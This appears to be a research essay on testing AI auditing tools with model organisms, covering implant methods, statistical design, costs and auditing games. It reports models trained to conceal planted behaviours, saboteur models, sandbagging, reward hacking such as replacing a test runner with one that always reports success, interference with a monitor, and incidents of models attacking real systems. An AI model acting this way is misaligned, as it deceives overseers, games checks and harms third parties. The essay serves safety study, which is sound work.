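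Controls also let testers subtract the reports a tool would have made anyway. If a tool names flattery in 60 per cent of flattering organisms and in 25 per cent of controls from the same method (invented figures), only 35 percentage points reflect the behaviour. Shenoy and colleagues had no such controls for their sandbagging test.

Some tools inherently produce false reports. Sheshadri and colleagues found that steering a model towards honesty often made it confess to misalignment it did not have, which sent the agent after false leads. On document-trained models with SFT concealment, the agent did 11 points worse with this tool than with chat alone. In a test without controls, false confessions show up only as a lower success rate.

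Some reports about a control can be true, though. Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove Llama's existing quirks, and an auditor may find one of those instead of the planted behaviour. Testers should also run the tool on the parent model. If it makes the same report there, they should check whether the parent actually behaves that way before they call the report a false alarm.

Before a sealed test, developers should also freeze the threshold for raising an alarm, setting it on controls from familiar methods. With all its tools, Egler and colleagues' agent detected 56.2 per cent of harmful fine-tuning at a threshold with 1 per cent false alarms, but only 6.2 per cent at a threshold with none. This configuration included 100 audits of harmless models, so the two thresholds differed by a single false alarm. A developer who chose the threshold after seeing the scores could greatly change the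 reported result. If the tool also flags harmless models from the held-out method at the frozen threshold, it is responding to the unfamiliar training rather than to a hidden behaviour.

### How many methods a test needs

Results from a few held-out methods are useful mainly as a guide to other methods that nobody has tried. How good a guide they are depends on two kinds of variation. Suppose that the tool's score on organism j from method i is

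yᵢⱼ = μ + aᵢ + eᵢⱼ

where μ is the average over all methods, aᵢ is how much easier or harder method i is than average, and eᵢⱼ is everything particular to one organism. If a has standard deviation σₘ and e has standard deviation σₑ, then with M methods and n organisms per method the standard error of the estimated average is

SE = √( σ²ₘ/M + σ²ₑ/(Mn) )

More organisms per method reduce only the second term.

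Published results suggest that both kinds of variation are large. For the distilled students in Szablewski and colleagues' study, average oracle accuracy varies across the three kinds of teacher with a standard deviation of about 12 points. Results vary even more between behaviours. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues' chat-only agent succeeded in 60 of 64 runs on the model that puts animal welfare first, but in only 17 of 64 on the model that defers to users. The table uses invented but plausible values of 15 points for σₘ and 30 for σₑ.

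| Methods (M) | Organisms per method (n) | Organisms in all | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 12.5 points | ±160 points |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 10.8 points | ±137 points |
| 5 | 4 | 20 | 9.5 points | ±26 points |
| 10 | 2 | 20 | 8.2 points | ±19 points |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 5.6 points | ±13 points |

Twenty organisms from five methods give a more precise answer than two hundred from two. The gap is even larger in the last column, because in practice the testers have to estimate σₘ from the methods they have. With two methods, they have only one between-method difference to base that estimate on. The usual correction for this, Student's t-distribution, then multiplies the standard error by 12.7, which makes the margin wider than the whole scale from 0 to 100. With five methods, the multiplier is 2.8.

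The crossed design can reduce σₑ. Because every behaviour is planted with every method, the testers can calculate a transfer gap for each behaviour, and the differences between easy and hard behaviours cancel out. They then apply the formula to these gaps instead of the raw scores. But all the gaps rely on the same results for familiar methods, so an error in those results affects every gap, and adding held-out methods does not reduce it.

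When an auditing tool is trained, results can also vary because two training runs can produce adapters of different quality. A gap measured with a single adapter could partly reflect an unlucky run. Boëlle and colleagues averaged results over six adapters per setting on AuditBench and ten per setting on their other tasks.

The formula also treats the methods as independent draws, but five variants of transcript distillation with different data generators have so much in common that the designer may learn little more from them than from two. Spreading the held-out methods over several rungs of the ladder is better than taking them all from one.

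A small test can still give a clear negative result. If the claim is only about one held-out method, the first term does not matter, and with a hundred organisms from that method the standard error for the invented values is 3 points. A corrected gap of 20 points would then be strong evidence that the tool's performance depends on the implant method, though it would not show how well the tool would do on another new method.

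## What diverse implant methods cost and when they are worth it

Testing a tool on five held-out implant methods gives a much more precise result than testing it on two, but each method takes effort to implement. Some of that effort is repeated for every organism. The rest goes into getting a new method to produce usable organisms, and is the same whether the developers then train two organisms or twenty.

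### What goes into one organism

The AuditBench recipe is detailed enough to itemise. The table shows what Sheshadri and colleagues needed for each behaviour.

| Item | Amount | Can a new method reuse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Planting data | 40,000 documents, or 6,000 transcripts | Rarely |
| Planting | One pass through the data: 5,000 training steps for documents, 750 for transcripts | No |
| Concealment | Attempts to extract confessions, rewritten answers, 1,000 demonstrations of the behaviour and a second adapter | The data, but not the training |
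| Behaviour strength | 50 test conversations per organism, scored by a language model | The scenarios |
| Validation | 50 attempts to make each organism confess, and a search for behaviours that nobody planted | The prompts |

The planting data for all 14 behaviours came to 560,000 documents and 84,000 transcripts. Other developers may need far fewer. One of the Gemma organisms that Szablewski and colleagues trained learned its preference for Italian food from 80 documents, and the OLMo organism with false beliefs about cakes was trained on 960. These are small models with simple behaviours that appear in only a minority of their answers, so datasets of this size might not be enough to plant a subtle political loyalty in a 70-billion-parameter model.

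The confessions in the concealment data came from a Claude model playing PRISM-4, not from the organisms themselves, so the same conversations can train organisms made with any planting method. But sharing training data makes the methods less distinct. Every AuditBench organism, including those trained on documents, also learned from 1,000 of the demonstrations used in transcript distillation. A developer who held out one of the two planting methods would still have some of its data in the development models.

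Making the behaviour equally strong under every method, which AuditBench did not attempt, takes extra work. Szablewski and colleagues had to tune the training of each organism, test the finished model on 1,435 prompts, and check their automatic judge against 1,000 labelled answers for each behaviour. Developers can do much of this without extra training runs by saving a model at several points during one run and keeping the version in which the behaviour has the right strength.

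Published recipes probably understate the cost of validation. Wang and colleagues list eleven earlier works on model organisms. All of them report how often the behaviour appears, but none fully reports the quality of ordinary chat. Failed runs also cost money. A commenter on Arcadia Alignment's note fine-tuned all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and could not stop it from losing its ability to reason. With LoRA the outcome varied, and some models came out completely normal.

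Validation saves the most work when it is done before the audits begin. In AuditBench, the investigator agent writes 25,000 tokens in each of 11,648 audits, or about 290 million tokens in total. When Sheshadri and colleagues found the misplaced user messages in their KTO data, they had to retrain the affected organisms and repeat these audits. They had also used about 17,000 further samples to try to reproduce other odd behaviours the first scan had flagged, nearly all without success.

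### Why integrated training costs more

To plant a behaviour after ordinary training, developers need only a finished model and the planting data. For integrated training, they also need the model from before the relevant stage, all the original data for that stage, and the code to reproduce it. They must also rerun the whole stage for every organism, even though the planting data make up only a few per cent of the examples.

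Szablewski and colleagues report that an integrated run took about four hours on four H100 graphics processors, or 16 H100-hours. A post-hoc run took about half an hour on a single A100, an older and slower model. The whole project used around 192 H100-hours and 62 A100-hours. The H100 total is enough for twelve integrated runs. The project needed all twelve, nine for the integrated organisms and three for reruns without planted data to make starting points and reference models, so the estimate seems to leave little room for abandoned attempts.

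They do not convert these figures into money, and there seems to be no published dollar cost for a complete implant method. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, an integrated run on their one-billion-parameter models costs about $48. Computing time grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so the same run on a 70-billion-parameter model might cost around $3,400, and probably more because a model that large has to be spread over many processors. Outsiders can't do such a run unless the model's developer has published the training data.

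Preparing the data takes work too. The easiest way to plant a behaviour in preference data is to find pairs in which only the rejected answer shows it, then swap the labels. Szablewski and colleagues abandoned this method after early experiments. It works only for behaviours already in the data, and it also rewards answers originally marked as worse for unrelated reasons, such as safety. For most of their other data, they first had to find examples on the right subject. They had a language model label between 7,000 and 20,000 examples, then trained a simple classifier on those labels to search the whole dataset.

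Developers can save some money by training the integrated organism first and adjusting the cheaper ones to match its strength. They could also plant several behaviours in one rerun, since each needs only a small share of the data. But an auditor who finds one behaviour may get a hint about the others, and the developers can no longer adjust each one's strength separately.

### How many organisms to make with each method

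Let F be the fixed cost of a method and c the cost of each organism made with it. F covers writing the pipeline, finding training settings that work and learning the method's typical faults. Most of F is probably staff time, which none of these teams reports. The cost c covers the planting data for one behaviour, the training run, strength matching and the audits.

A test with M methods and n organisms from each costs

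B = M(F + nc)

The squared standard error of the tool's average score is (σ²ₘ + σ²ₑ/n)/M, where σₘ is the variation between methods and σₑ the variation between organisms from the same method. Replacing M with B/(F + nc) gives

SE² = (σ²ₘF + σ²ₑc + σ²ₘcn + σ²ₑF/n) / B

Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on n. One grows as n increases and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. Solving σ²ₘcn = σ²ₑF/n gives the best number of organisms per method:

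n* = √(σ²ₑF / (σ²ₘc))

The best number of organisms per method does not depend on the budget B, so a developer with more money should add methods and keep that number the same.

Suppose, using invented values, that a new method costs $9,000 to set up and each organism costs $1,000. If σₘ is 15 points and σₑ is 30, n* is √(900 × 9,000 / (225 × 1,000)), which is 6. A method with six organisms costs $15,000, so a budget of $75,000 pays for five methods. The table compares this with other ways of spending up to $75,000.

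| Methods | Organisms per method | Cost | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 | $74,000 | 11.3 points | ±144 points |
| 3 | 16 | $75,000 | 9.7 points | ±42 points |
| 4 | 9 | $72,000 | 9.0 points | ±29 points |
| 5 | 6 | $75,000 | 8.7 points | ±24 points |
| 6 | 3 | $72,000 | 9.4 points | ±24 points |
| 7 | 1 | $70,000 | 12.7 points | ±31 points |

Four to six methods all give a similar standard error, so rough cost estimates are enough. The margin in the last column also allows for having to estimate σₘ from the methods themselves, which is easier with more of them. By that measure, six methods do as well as five. Planting the same behaviours with every method and comparing results behaviour by behaviour makes σₑ smaller. Halving σₑ would reduce n* from 6 to 3.

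The formula assumes that all methods cost the same, but integrated training costs more. Once the developers have chosen their methods, they will get the most precise estimate from the remaining money if they make the number of organisms from each method proportional to 1/√c, where c is the cost per organism. If an integrated organism costs 16 times as much as a post-hoc one, they should make a quarter as many integrated organisms as post-hoc ones.

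### Other claims on the money

Adding more methods makes the average more precise but doesn't correct a fault that all the methods share. This is one reason researchers disagree about what kind of model organism to build next.

Szablewski and colleagues argue for keeping the present variety of behaviours and adding organisms trained in other ways. They regard each organism as one sample from a wide range of possible training choices, and their results show that scores on one sample poorly predict scores on another. The tool that finds leaked training data by ranking a model's completions illustrates the problem with using too few training methods. In their reply to Arcadia Alignment, its developers reported that an auditor using it found the behaviour in 73 per cent of AuditBench audits and almost always succeeded on the document-trained organisms, though they had yet to publish these results.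 Adding more document-trained organisms would therefore reveal almost nothing new about such a tool.

Arcadia Alignment would rather make model organisms that are closer to ordinary models. It asks whether the behaviour could arise and persist in a plausible commercial training process, and whether the finished model still behaves like something a company might deploy. Wang and colleagues share the second concern, and argue that results on damaged organisms may not apply to undamaged models. This is the best reason not to put all the effort into varying the implant methods, because an average over ten methods is still misleading if all ten damage the model in a way that ordinary training does not.

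But variety can shrink if every team improves its organisms in the same way. Wang and colleagues recommend DPO over SFT because it does less damage. If everyone took this advice, benchmarks would contain only DPO organisms, and a tool could become fitted to them. It would be better to use their measurements as a minimum standard for organisms made by any method. Arcadia Alignment also warns against training organisms just to score well on such measures, since an organism could score well and still be unrealistic.

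Testing on more behaviours is useful because results vary so much between them. With summaries of conversations held by the auditing agent Petri, the AuditBench investigator succeeded in 41 of 64 runs on the model that defers to users, compared with 17 using chat alone. On the model that puts animal welfare first, the summaries reduced its successes from 60 to 37. Testing only one of these behaviours would have led to the wrong choice of tool for the other. New behaviours also take fairly little work to add, because the AuditBench pipeline needs little more than a written description to produce the data. However, they can't reveal whether a tool relies on the signature of a familiar training method, since every new organism made with that method has the same signature.

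According to Arcadia Alignment, developers testing a safety technique may prefer severe organisms, which show the problem strongly and reliably, because these give a cautious estimate of how well the technique works. A severe behaviour such as flattery in every answer can be easy for an audit to catch, though. The more useful worst case for auditing is a model deliberately made hard to audit, like the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging models. Arcadia Alignment does not plan to prioritise organisms of this kind. They are valuable for a final test of a tool that already works, but they cannot help a developer choose between tools if every tool scores close to zero on them.

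If a tool has been developed on a single implant method, adding a second and third is probably the most useful step, because nothing else on this list can show whether the tool is fitted to the first. For a benchmark that already has several methods, making one of them realistic may be more useful than adding another variation on post-hoc fine-tuning.

### Whether a poorly made organism is worth having

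Researchers with a limited budget may have to choose between making a few careful model organisms with a familiar method and making some rough ones with a new method. Whether the rough ones are useful depends on what is wrong with them.

An organism that barely shows its planted behaviour is useless for testing an auditing tool. If an organism leaks its training data, the tool can succeed easily, so success is weak evidence that the tool generalises. But if a tool that works on familiar organisms fails on a leaky organism made with a new method, the failure strongly suggests that the tool relied on something the new organism lacks.

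An organism that has lost abilities a tool depends on can be a harder test of that tool. The original car-buying organisms gave no reasons for their decisions about cars, even when an auditor asked, so a good method of questioning could have failed on them. Success on such an organism is more impressive, provided that the damage itself does not reveal the behaviour. Harmless controls with the same damage can help to check this.

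Rough organisms are therefore worth keeping if the testers know their faults and decide before the test which results will count. They are risky to use if nobody has checked them for faults. For example, models that show a behaviour only because of a written instruction need no training, but those made by Szablewski and colleagues showed the behaviour on up to 12.5 per cent of unrelated prompts, even after the researchers repeatedly rewrote the instructions. The researchers left these models out of their main results and used them only as teachers.

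Some repairs need no further training. If the planted behaviour is in a LoRA adapter, developers can blend the organism back towards its parent by turning down a single setting that scales the adapter. Wang and colleagues point out that this has the same effect as averaging the weights. The developers still have to measure the behaviour again at each setting.

### Cheaper sources of variety

Reusing other researchers' organisms takes the least work. Shenoy and colleagues trained 682 organisms for their introspection adapter, but tested it on 68 that other teams had designed or released, or that followed another team's published attack. These 68 covered several planting methods, three forms of concealment and a red team's attempts to defeat auditors. Developing them all from scratch would have been a large project.

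Reusing other teams' organisms has several limits. An introspection adapter works only on models with the same parent, so Shenoy and colleagues needed versions of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Organisms from different teams usually differ in behaviour and strength as well as method, which makes a failure hard to explain. They are also public, so the tool's developers may have already seen results on them. They also keep any faults from their original training, as anyone who used the first AuditBench KTO models would have found.

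Reusing another team's behaviours and implanting them with a different training method may be a better use of effort. Wang and colleagues did this when they retrained the car-buying organisms with DPO. They didn't have to invent new behaviours, and the comparison was much cleaner than one between unrelated organisms.

Changing the data generator also takes little work, because the training code, judge and test prompts stay the same, but the strength usually has to be matched again. When Szablewski and colleagues switched to invented data for their submarine organisms, the unmixed transcript version needed 2,688 examples instead of 1,040. A new generator leaves the training objective and stage unchanged, so it cannot expose a tool that relies on either.

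Distillation takes the idea further by using another organism as the generator. Activation oracles had a success rate of 6.0 per cent on students of post-hoc DPO teachers, compared with 10.8 per cent on integrated organisms. Szablewski and colleagues therefore recommend these students as cheap, difficult tests that need no access to the original training data. However, a student that is as hard to audit as an integrated organism is not necessarily as realistic, because it still learns its behaviour in a separate final step. Success rates this low also make it hard to compare tools.

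Every method takes less compute on a small base model. A developer could try ten methods on a one-billion-parameter model in an afternoon, then build the most promising ones on a larger model. But the results on one model may not predict the results on another. The ranking of methods sometimes changed between OLMo and Gemma, even though they are about the same size. Szablewski and colleagues also think their models are probably too small for more sophisticated behaviours such as deception. A tool may also need a larger model to work, as introspection adapters did. Small models are good for finding mistakes in a new pipeline, but a tool meant for large models still needs to be tested on some large model organisms.

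### The cost of clearing the wrong model

These costs have to be set against those of the opposite error, in which a company releases a harmful model because its auditing tool recognises only familiar implants. Let q be the probability of this error, L the loss it would cause, and d the probability that a test with held-out methods would reveal the tool's weakness and stop the release. A test that costs K pays for itself if

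q · d · L > K

If d is one half and q is 1 per cent, the $75,000 test in the earlier example is worth its cost when the loss would exceed $15 million. If q is 0.1 per cent, the loss would have to exceed $150 million. Nobody knows the real values, but a serious failure in a widely used model could plausibly cost more than $150 million. Developers can also spread the cost over many releases by sharing the same organisms, at least until they use them to improve their tools.

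The argument is weaker where the company has other good safeguards, because the tool's mistake is then less likely to lead to a release. It fails if nobody would act on a bad result, since d is then zero. A test can also do harm by leading people to reject a useful tool, for instance because the organisms from the new method were faulty. This is a reason to spend part of the budget on validation and controls, even if it means testing with fewer methods.

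Sheshadri and colleagues argue more generally for varied training methods because nobody knows which kind best imitates the difficulty of auditing future models. A benchmark with only one kind may give false confidence in tools that fail on harder targets. The results so far suggest that this is a practical concern, since their white-box tools helped the agent on one of the four training configurations and made it perform worse on two others.

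### When one method is enough

Early on, developers often need to find out whether a tool works at all, and they can do this with little effort using organisms from one method. Quick tests on these organisms can help them find programming errors, rule out useless settings and check that a change has not broken something that worked before.

Even then, failure on one method is not always a good reason to abandon a tool. In Szablewski and colleagues' experiments, no method was consistently the easiest to audit, so a promising tool could do badly on the one method its developers happened to choose. Testing the tool on a few organisms made with a second cheap method would reduce this risk and cost less than a full test.

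One method can also be enough when the claim covers only that method. A company that wants to detect customers who fine-tune its model on harmful conversations can test its tool on models trained that way, with varied data and harmless controls. A researcher studying how DPO changes a model's activations doesn't need models trained on synthetic documents. More methods are needed when someone proposes to use the tool on models that could have acquired the behaviour through a different kind of training.

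## What success on unseen implants says about models nobody implanted

Testing on one implant method is most clearly inadequate for commercial models, because nobody knows which part of their training might have caused a problem. If an auditing tool finds behaviours planted by several methods its developers never saw, it evidently does not depend on the signatures of the familiar methods. But it may still depend on something that all planted behaviours share, which misalignment that arose by itself might lack.

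### What nearly all implants share

Implant methods differ in their data, objective and stage of training, but the model organisms they produce share several features that could help an auditing tool.

| Shared feature | How a tool could depend on it | What may be different in a commercial model |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers chose the behaviour in advance | The behaviour fits into a sentence, and there are prompts known to bring it out | The problem may be a loose set of tendencies that nobody has described |
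| The change is narrow | One odd habit stands out in a model that is otherwise much like its parent | Training changed thousands of habits together |
| The change is usually a LoRA adapter | The difference in each weight matrix has a limited rank, so it is easier to isolate | Training adjusted all the weights freely |
| A clean earlier version exists | The tool can subtract the parent and examine what is left | There may be no version known to be free of the problem |

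The strength check makes the organisms even more alike because it leaves only behaviours that researchers know how to trigger, which may not be true of a real problem.

Holding out methods cannot reveal whether a tool relies on a feature that all the test organisms share. The same is true of a signature that every method leaves. For example, one tool might find 60 per cent of behaviours when a clean earlier version of the model exists and 5 per cent when it does not, while a better tool finds 60 per cent in both cases. If every organism has a clean earlier version, both tools score 60 per cent on every method, so no split of the methods can distinguish them. Harmless controls don't solve this problem, because they can show that a tool raises an alarm whenever an adapter is present, but not that it needs an adapter to find anything.

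The only remedy is to make organisms that lack the feature, and some features are easier to remove than others. Szablewski and colleagues avoided adapters by training every weight, and their integrated training made the change much less narrow. They still had a clean version for comparison, because they reran the same training stage without the planted data. The first feature in the table is the hardest to remove, because researchers who plant a behaviour have by definition chosen it.

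### A behaviour that was there from the start

The introspection adapter of Shenoy and colleagues comes closest to a test that doesn't need a clean earlier version of the model. The adapter normally reports behaviours newly added to a known parent model. To audit a finished commercial model, a developer would have to plant known behaviours in copies of that model and train an adapter to report them. The developer would then attach the adapter to the commercial model and hope that it reports a problem the model had all along.

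Shenoy and colleagues imitated this in the experiment described earlier, using two AuditBench organisms as the parents. Correct reports fell from 22 and 26 per cent when the behaviour was new to 8 and 10 per cent when the parent already had it. They trained these adapters on only two categories of added behaviour, harmful roleplay and backdoors, and left out the DPO stage.

Shenoy and colleagues were surprised that any correct reports remained, since the adapter could have learned to treat the parent's habits as normal. The result is therefore some evidence that a tool can find a problem without a clean version to compare with. It also gives a rough idea of how much is lost without that comparison, which here was more than half of the correct reports.

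The experiment lacks the other features of a natural problem. Researchers planted both behaviours by training adapters on transcripts, and each was distinct enough to describe in a sentence. It is also hard to know from only two behaviours how typical the fall is. An integrated organism would be a more realistic parent.

A rate of 8 to 10 per cent would also be difficult to use in a real audit. False reports are most common when the adapter is attached to the parent, as this kind of audit requires. Shenoy and colleagues could pick out the correct reports because they knew the answer, but an auditor would have to find them among many false ones without knowing it. It might help to train several adapters on quite different sets of behaviours and look for reports they share, since false reports tend to come from each adapter's own training set.

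### Planted models in risk reports and system cards

Developers already cite audits of models with planted behaviours as evidence about commercial models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic cited "model organism exercises" to support the claim that its model could not undermine the alignment assessment, the set of tests meant to find misalignment before release. It used them the same way in its sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6.

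Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, gives the fullest account. Anthropic counts four exercises but describes five, perhaps because one used written instructions instead of training.

| Models audited | Result |
|---|---|
| A Claude 3.5 Haiku model with a hidden objective | Human investigators found the behaviour and its cause |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to show ten odd behaviours | An automated audit found seven without human help |
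| Four Claude Sonnet 4 models that had learned reward hacking | The automated audit rated all four as less aligned than comparison models |
| Three Claude Sonnet 4.5 models trained to sabotage Anthropic | A human working with an automated agent found all three |
| A model that sabotages code with the help of a memory file | The audit did not find it |

The model in the last exercise introduces bugs into code, but only after someone has used it several times with the same external memory file. Its makers chose a behaviour that would be hard to find, but did not train the model to hide or deny it. The behaviour never appeared during the audit.

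Anthropic concluded that its alignment assessment may miss behaviours that occur rarely or never in the audit and in internal trial use. It added that a real model with this flaw would do no harm unless the company started using it in a way that triggered the flaw, for instance with a new tool. Anthropic's monitoring of models in use did detect the sabotage, and its monitoring of reinforcement learning flagged the model's training data.

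The conclusion about the audit is suitably modest, but the success in flagging the training data depends on the data showing the behaviour, as they do for most implants. Natural misalignment might leave no such evidence. In the same document, Anthropic lists several ways a model could become misaligned without visible signs in its post-training data. A bad habit could survive from pre-training, which Anthropic believes is why some Claude models resorted to blackmail in tests. A model could also draw the wrong lesson from examples that are each harmless. Detecting the data behind a planted behaviour is no evidence that a monitor would detect either of these problems.

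System cards, the documents that developers publish with new models, also report audit results. In July 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 5 as its most aligned model to date on its automated behavioural audit. In September, it reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Opus 5 but better than Mythos 5 on overall misaligned behaviour. Such comparisons don't require a planted behaviour, but they can't show how much the audit missed in all of the models.

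Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) has the same limitation. This automated audit put ordinary Gemini models in 17 simulated work settings that gave them a reason to commit sabotage, and the models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of runs. Many cases came from overeagerness to pursue a goal or play a role. The audit can find misbehaviour that nobody planted, but nobody can calculate what share it found, because the full set of misbehaviour is unknown. Tests on models with planted behaviours can measure that share, but only for the planted behaviours.

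### Why a successful auditing game may prove little

One argument against relying on auditing games has four premises:

1. Researchers can only test an audit on misaligned models that they know how to make.
2. Those models are easier to catch than the ones that would matter most.
3. Auditors in a game have advantages that they would not have in a real audit.
4. There have been few games, mostly with weaker models than the ones awaiting release.

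If all four hold, success in a game is only a small reason to trust a clean result from a real audit.

Anthropic's experience supports the first premise. Its researchers have produced misaligned models, but small changes to its production training have not readily produced models that are subtly misaligned or that consistently pursue one bad aim. Anthropic treats this as some reassurance that such models are unlikely to arise by accident. It also means there are few such models to test an audit on.

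The best evidence on the second and third premises comes from the sabotage game. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, started from a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of Anthropic. They instructed it to sabotage the company's work, removed the instructions and its private reasoning from the transcripts, and trained three saboteurs on what remained. One was also trained on synthetic documents that explained why Claude had turned against the company. The researchers added two benign models, and an automated agent held about 2,100 test conversations with each of the five. A human auditor then had two hours to review the results and classified all five correctly.

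The saboteurs did little to avoid discovery. They sometimes deleted files or wrote openly about their aim, and Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model whose sabotage looked like honest mistakes would be much harder to catch. Even so, the automated agent's summary and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had flagged individual conversations with the other two, but lost this evidence when it combined thousands of results. The human auditor found that evidence by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

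Some of the evidence may also have depended on how the behaviours were implanted. The auditing agent obtained incriminating statements by prefilling the models' answers and reading their private reasoning. Treutlein and colleagues suspect these techniques might work only on models trained on instructed transcripts or synthetic documents. They think the audit would probably have succeeded anyway, because the auditor also saw all three models commit sabotage.

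The third premise is only partly true of this game. The auditor knew what kind of misconduct to look for, a considerable advantage. But it had only two hours for a lighter version of the usual audit, and the benign models behaved worse than Anthropic's released models do. If they had behaved as well as the released Claude Sonnet 4.5, the auditor could have identified the saboteurs from their scores at once. The comparison models had also gone through extra fine-tuning, which made the game harder and fairer.

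As for the fourth premise, three of the four exercises with trained models succeeded. Even if these had been independent trials of one audit, a 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate would run from about 19 to 99 per cent. They used different models and auditing methods, so the uncertainty is greater still. Anthropic also acknowledges that Mythos Preview is much more capable than the Sonnet 4 models in its reward-hacking exercise, which limits what we can infer about it from them.

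### Why failure still counts

The best reply accepts most of this argument. Even if success on planted models proves little, failure can be good evidence against a tool. Bayes' rule shows why:

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(result | reliable) / P(result | unreliable)

Here "reliable" means able to find misalignment that nobody planted. The table uses invented figures and assumes that, before the test, a tool is equally likely to be reliable or unreliable.

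| Test | Reliable tools that pass | Unreliable tools that pass | Chance of being reliable after a pass | Chance of being reliable after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy models from familiar methods | 95% | 80% | 54% | 20% |
| Harder models from unseen methods | 85% | 40% | 68% | 20% |

Almost every tool passes the easy test, so a pass hardly changes the odds that a tool is reliable, while a failure lowers them a great deal. A pass is more informative when the implant methods are unseen, because more of the unreliable tools fail. It still leaves plenty of doubt, and it could be less informative than the invented figures suggest if tools rely on features that all implants share.

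The reply assumes that a tool able to find natural misalignment would usually find planted behaviours as well. Anyone who accepts the second premise, that planted models are easier to catch, has reason to accept this. The assumption could still fail for a particular organism. A tool that follows a model's reasoning may do badly on an organism whose training damaged that reasoning, yet work well on a commercial model. Developers should therefore find out why a tool failed before rejecting it.

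### Organisms whose misbehaviour nobody demonstrated

On the top rung of the ladder of methods described earlier, researchers choose a flawed reward instead of an exact behaviour. Sometimes the model exploits the flaw and also becomes misaligned in ways that the reward never directly encouraged, which is called emergent misalignment.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family that learned during training to cheat on the tests of its code. As training went on, the model became more deceptive about its use of tools and more likely to sabotage oversight. Both behaviours became less common in a comparison model that did not learn to cheat. An auditor could look for the deception and sabotage, which no training example had demonstrated.

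In 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported strong and consistent emergent misalignment in Claude models that had learned reward hacking in the company's own training environments. Outsiders cannot use those environments, so Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), of the UK AI Security Institute, tried to reproduce the effect with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They think a good model organism should have a plausible training story, meaning that it became misaligned in roughly the way a real model might. They expect such an organism's internal representations to be more like those of the real model.

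They trained two Olmo 3 and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with three loopholes in the scoring. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them anyway. In another, the models were first trained on roughly 70,000 synthetic documents about the loopholes, and only the Olmo models learned to cheat. A third version, created by mistake, combined the documents with the prompt.

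Cheating was fairly consistent, but the wider misalignment was not. The table shows results for the smaller Olmo model, with two training runs per version. The overall score combines several tests of misalignment, and the last column comes from a test of whether the model frames a colleague.

| Training of Olmo 3 7B | Run | Overall misalignment | Frames a colleague |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 12.8% | 65% |
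| Documents | 2 | 10.0% | 39% |
| Documents and prompt | 1 | 10.1% | 44% |
| Documents and prompt | 2 | 14.8% | 71% |

Two runs of the same recipe can differ by more than 25 percentage points on the same behaviour, so a single answer key can't cover every model the recipe produces. This variation also makes it much harder to match the strength of a behaviour.

The source of the misalignment is also uncertain. The documents alone raised the overall score of the larger Olmo model and the larger GPT-OSS model before any reinforcement learning. One comparison model became slightly more misaligned even though its training had no loopholes. Golechha and colleagues also had to correct the tests, because the originals sometimes counted gibberish or confusion as misalignment. With an answer key based on those originals, an auditor would have been marked wrong for not reporting a problem that did not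 exist.

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b on a varied set of programming tasks without the documents, and the models discovered the loopholes themselves. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one set of tasks, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always reported success, although the researchers had believed that no single trick would work on every task.

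Both models came to cheat often but showed almost no other misalignment. Their scores stayed close to zero on six tests that Anthropic had used for emergent misalignment, except that Kimi sometimes interfered with a monitor, as it had before the training. The same two models became broadly misaligned after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code. A crossed test design requires planting the same behaviour with both kinds of training, and these results suggest that this may be impossible.

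Yudelson and Ivanov also ran the auditing agent Petri on GPT-OSS before and after the training, and found no systematic difference. Whether this counts as a failure depends on what Petri was supposed to find. Petri failed if the target was the model's cheating on programming tasks, but was probably right to find nothing if the target was broad misalignment. The researchers prefer the second reading, because their other tests agree with it and the cheating appeared mainly where the model could guess how to earn a reward.

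These organisms are more natural than most, but they still share features with planted ones. The researchers knew they were encouraging reward hacking and had the earlier model for comparison. The training was almost entirely about programming, and Golechha and colleagues trained LoRA adapters. A more natural origin would require broader training with flaws that nobody put there deliberately, but then nobody would know in advance whether there was anything to find.

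### Misbehaviour discovered after an audit

Real incidents can supply test cases that nobody planted. In 2026, Anthropic assessed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during security exercises. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present".

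The reason is similar to the one behind the memory file failure a few months earlier. Anthropic had never tested a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no solution within its permitted scope. In both cases, the audit did not create the situation in which the model misbehaved. Two cases are few, but here a failure on a planted model pointed to a weakness that also mattered for a model without an implant.

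The incidents also show how uncertain the explanation for a behaviour can be when nobody planted it. Anthropic first thought the models had attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated, but it later changed its mind. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same evidence without the earlier conversation were much more likely to recognise a real system. Editing the transcript to make a simulation less plausible hardly changed the model's actions until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the problem as biased reasoning and recklessness, but it found no single root cause in the training.

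An auditor who reported "confuses reality with a simulation" would have been right according to the first account and only partly right according to the second. Testers using such a case could mark reports against the observed actions, which are better established than their explanation. Anthropic has since built a simulated version of the exercise in which Mythos 5 takes a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Testers could try a tool on the three models to see whether it helps an auditor find the recklessness and rates Mythos 5 as the worst. The auditor would have to know nothing about the incidents, which is difficult to arrange now that Anthropic has published them.
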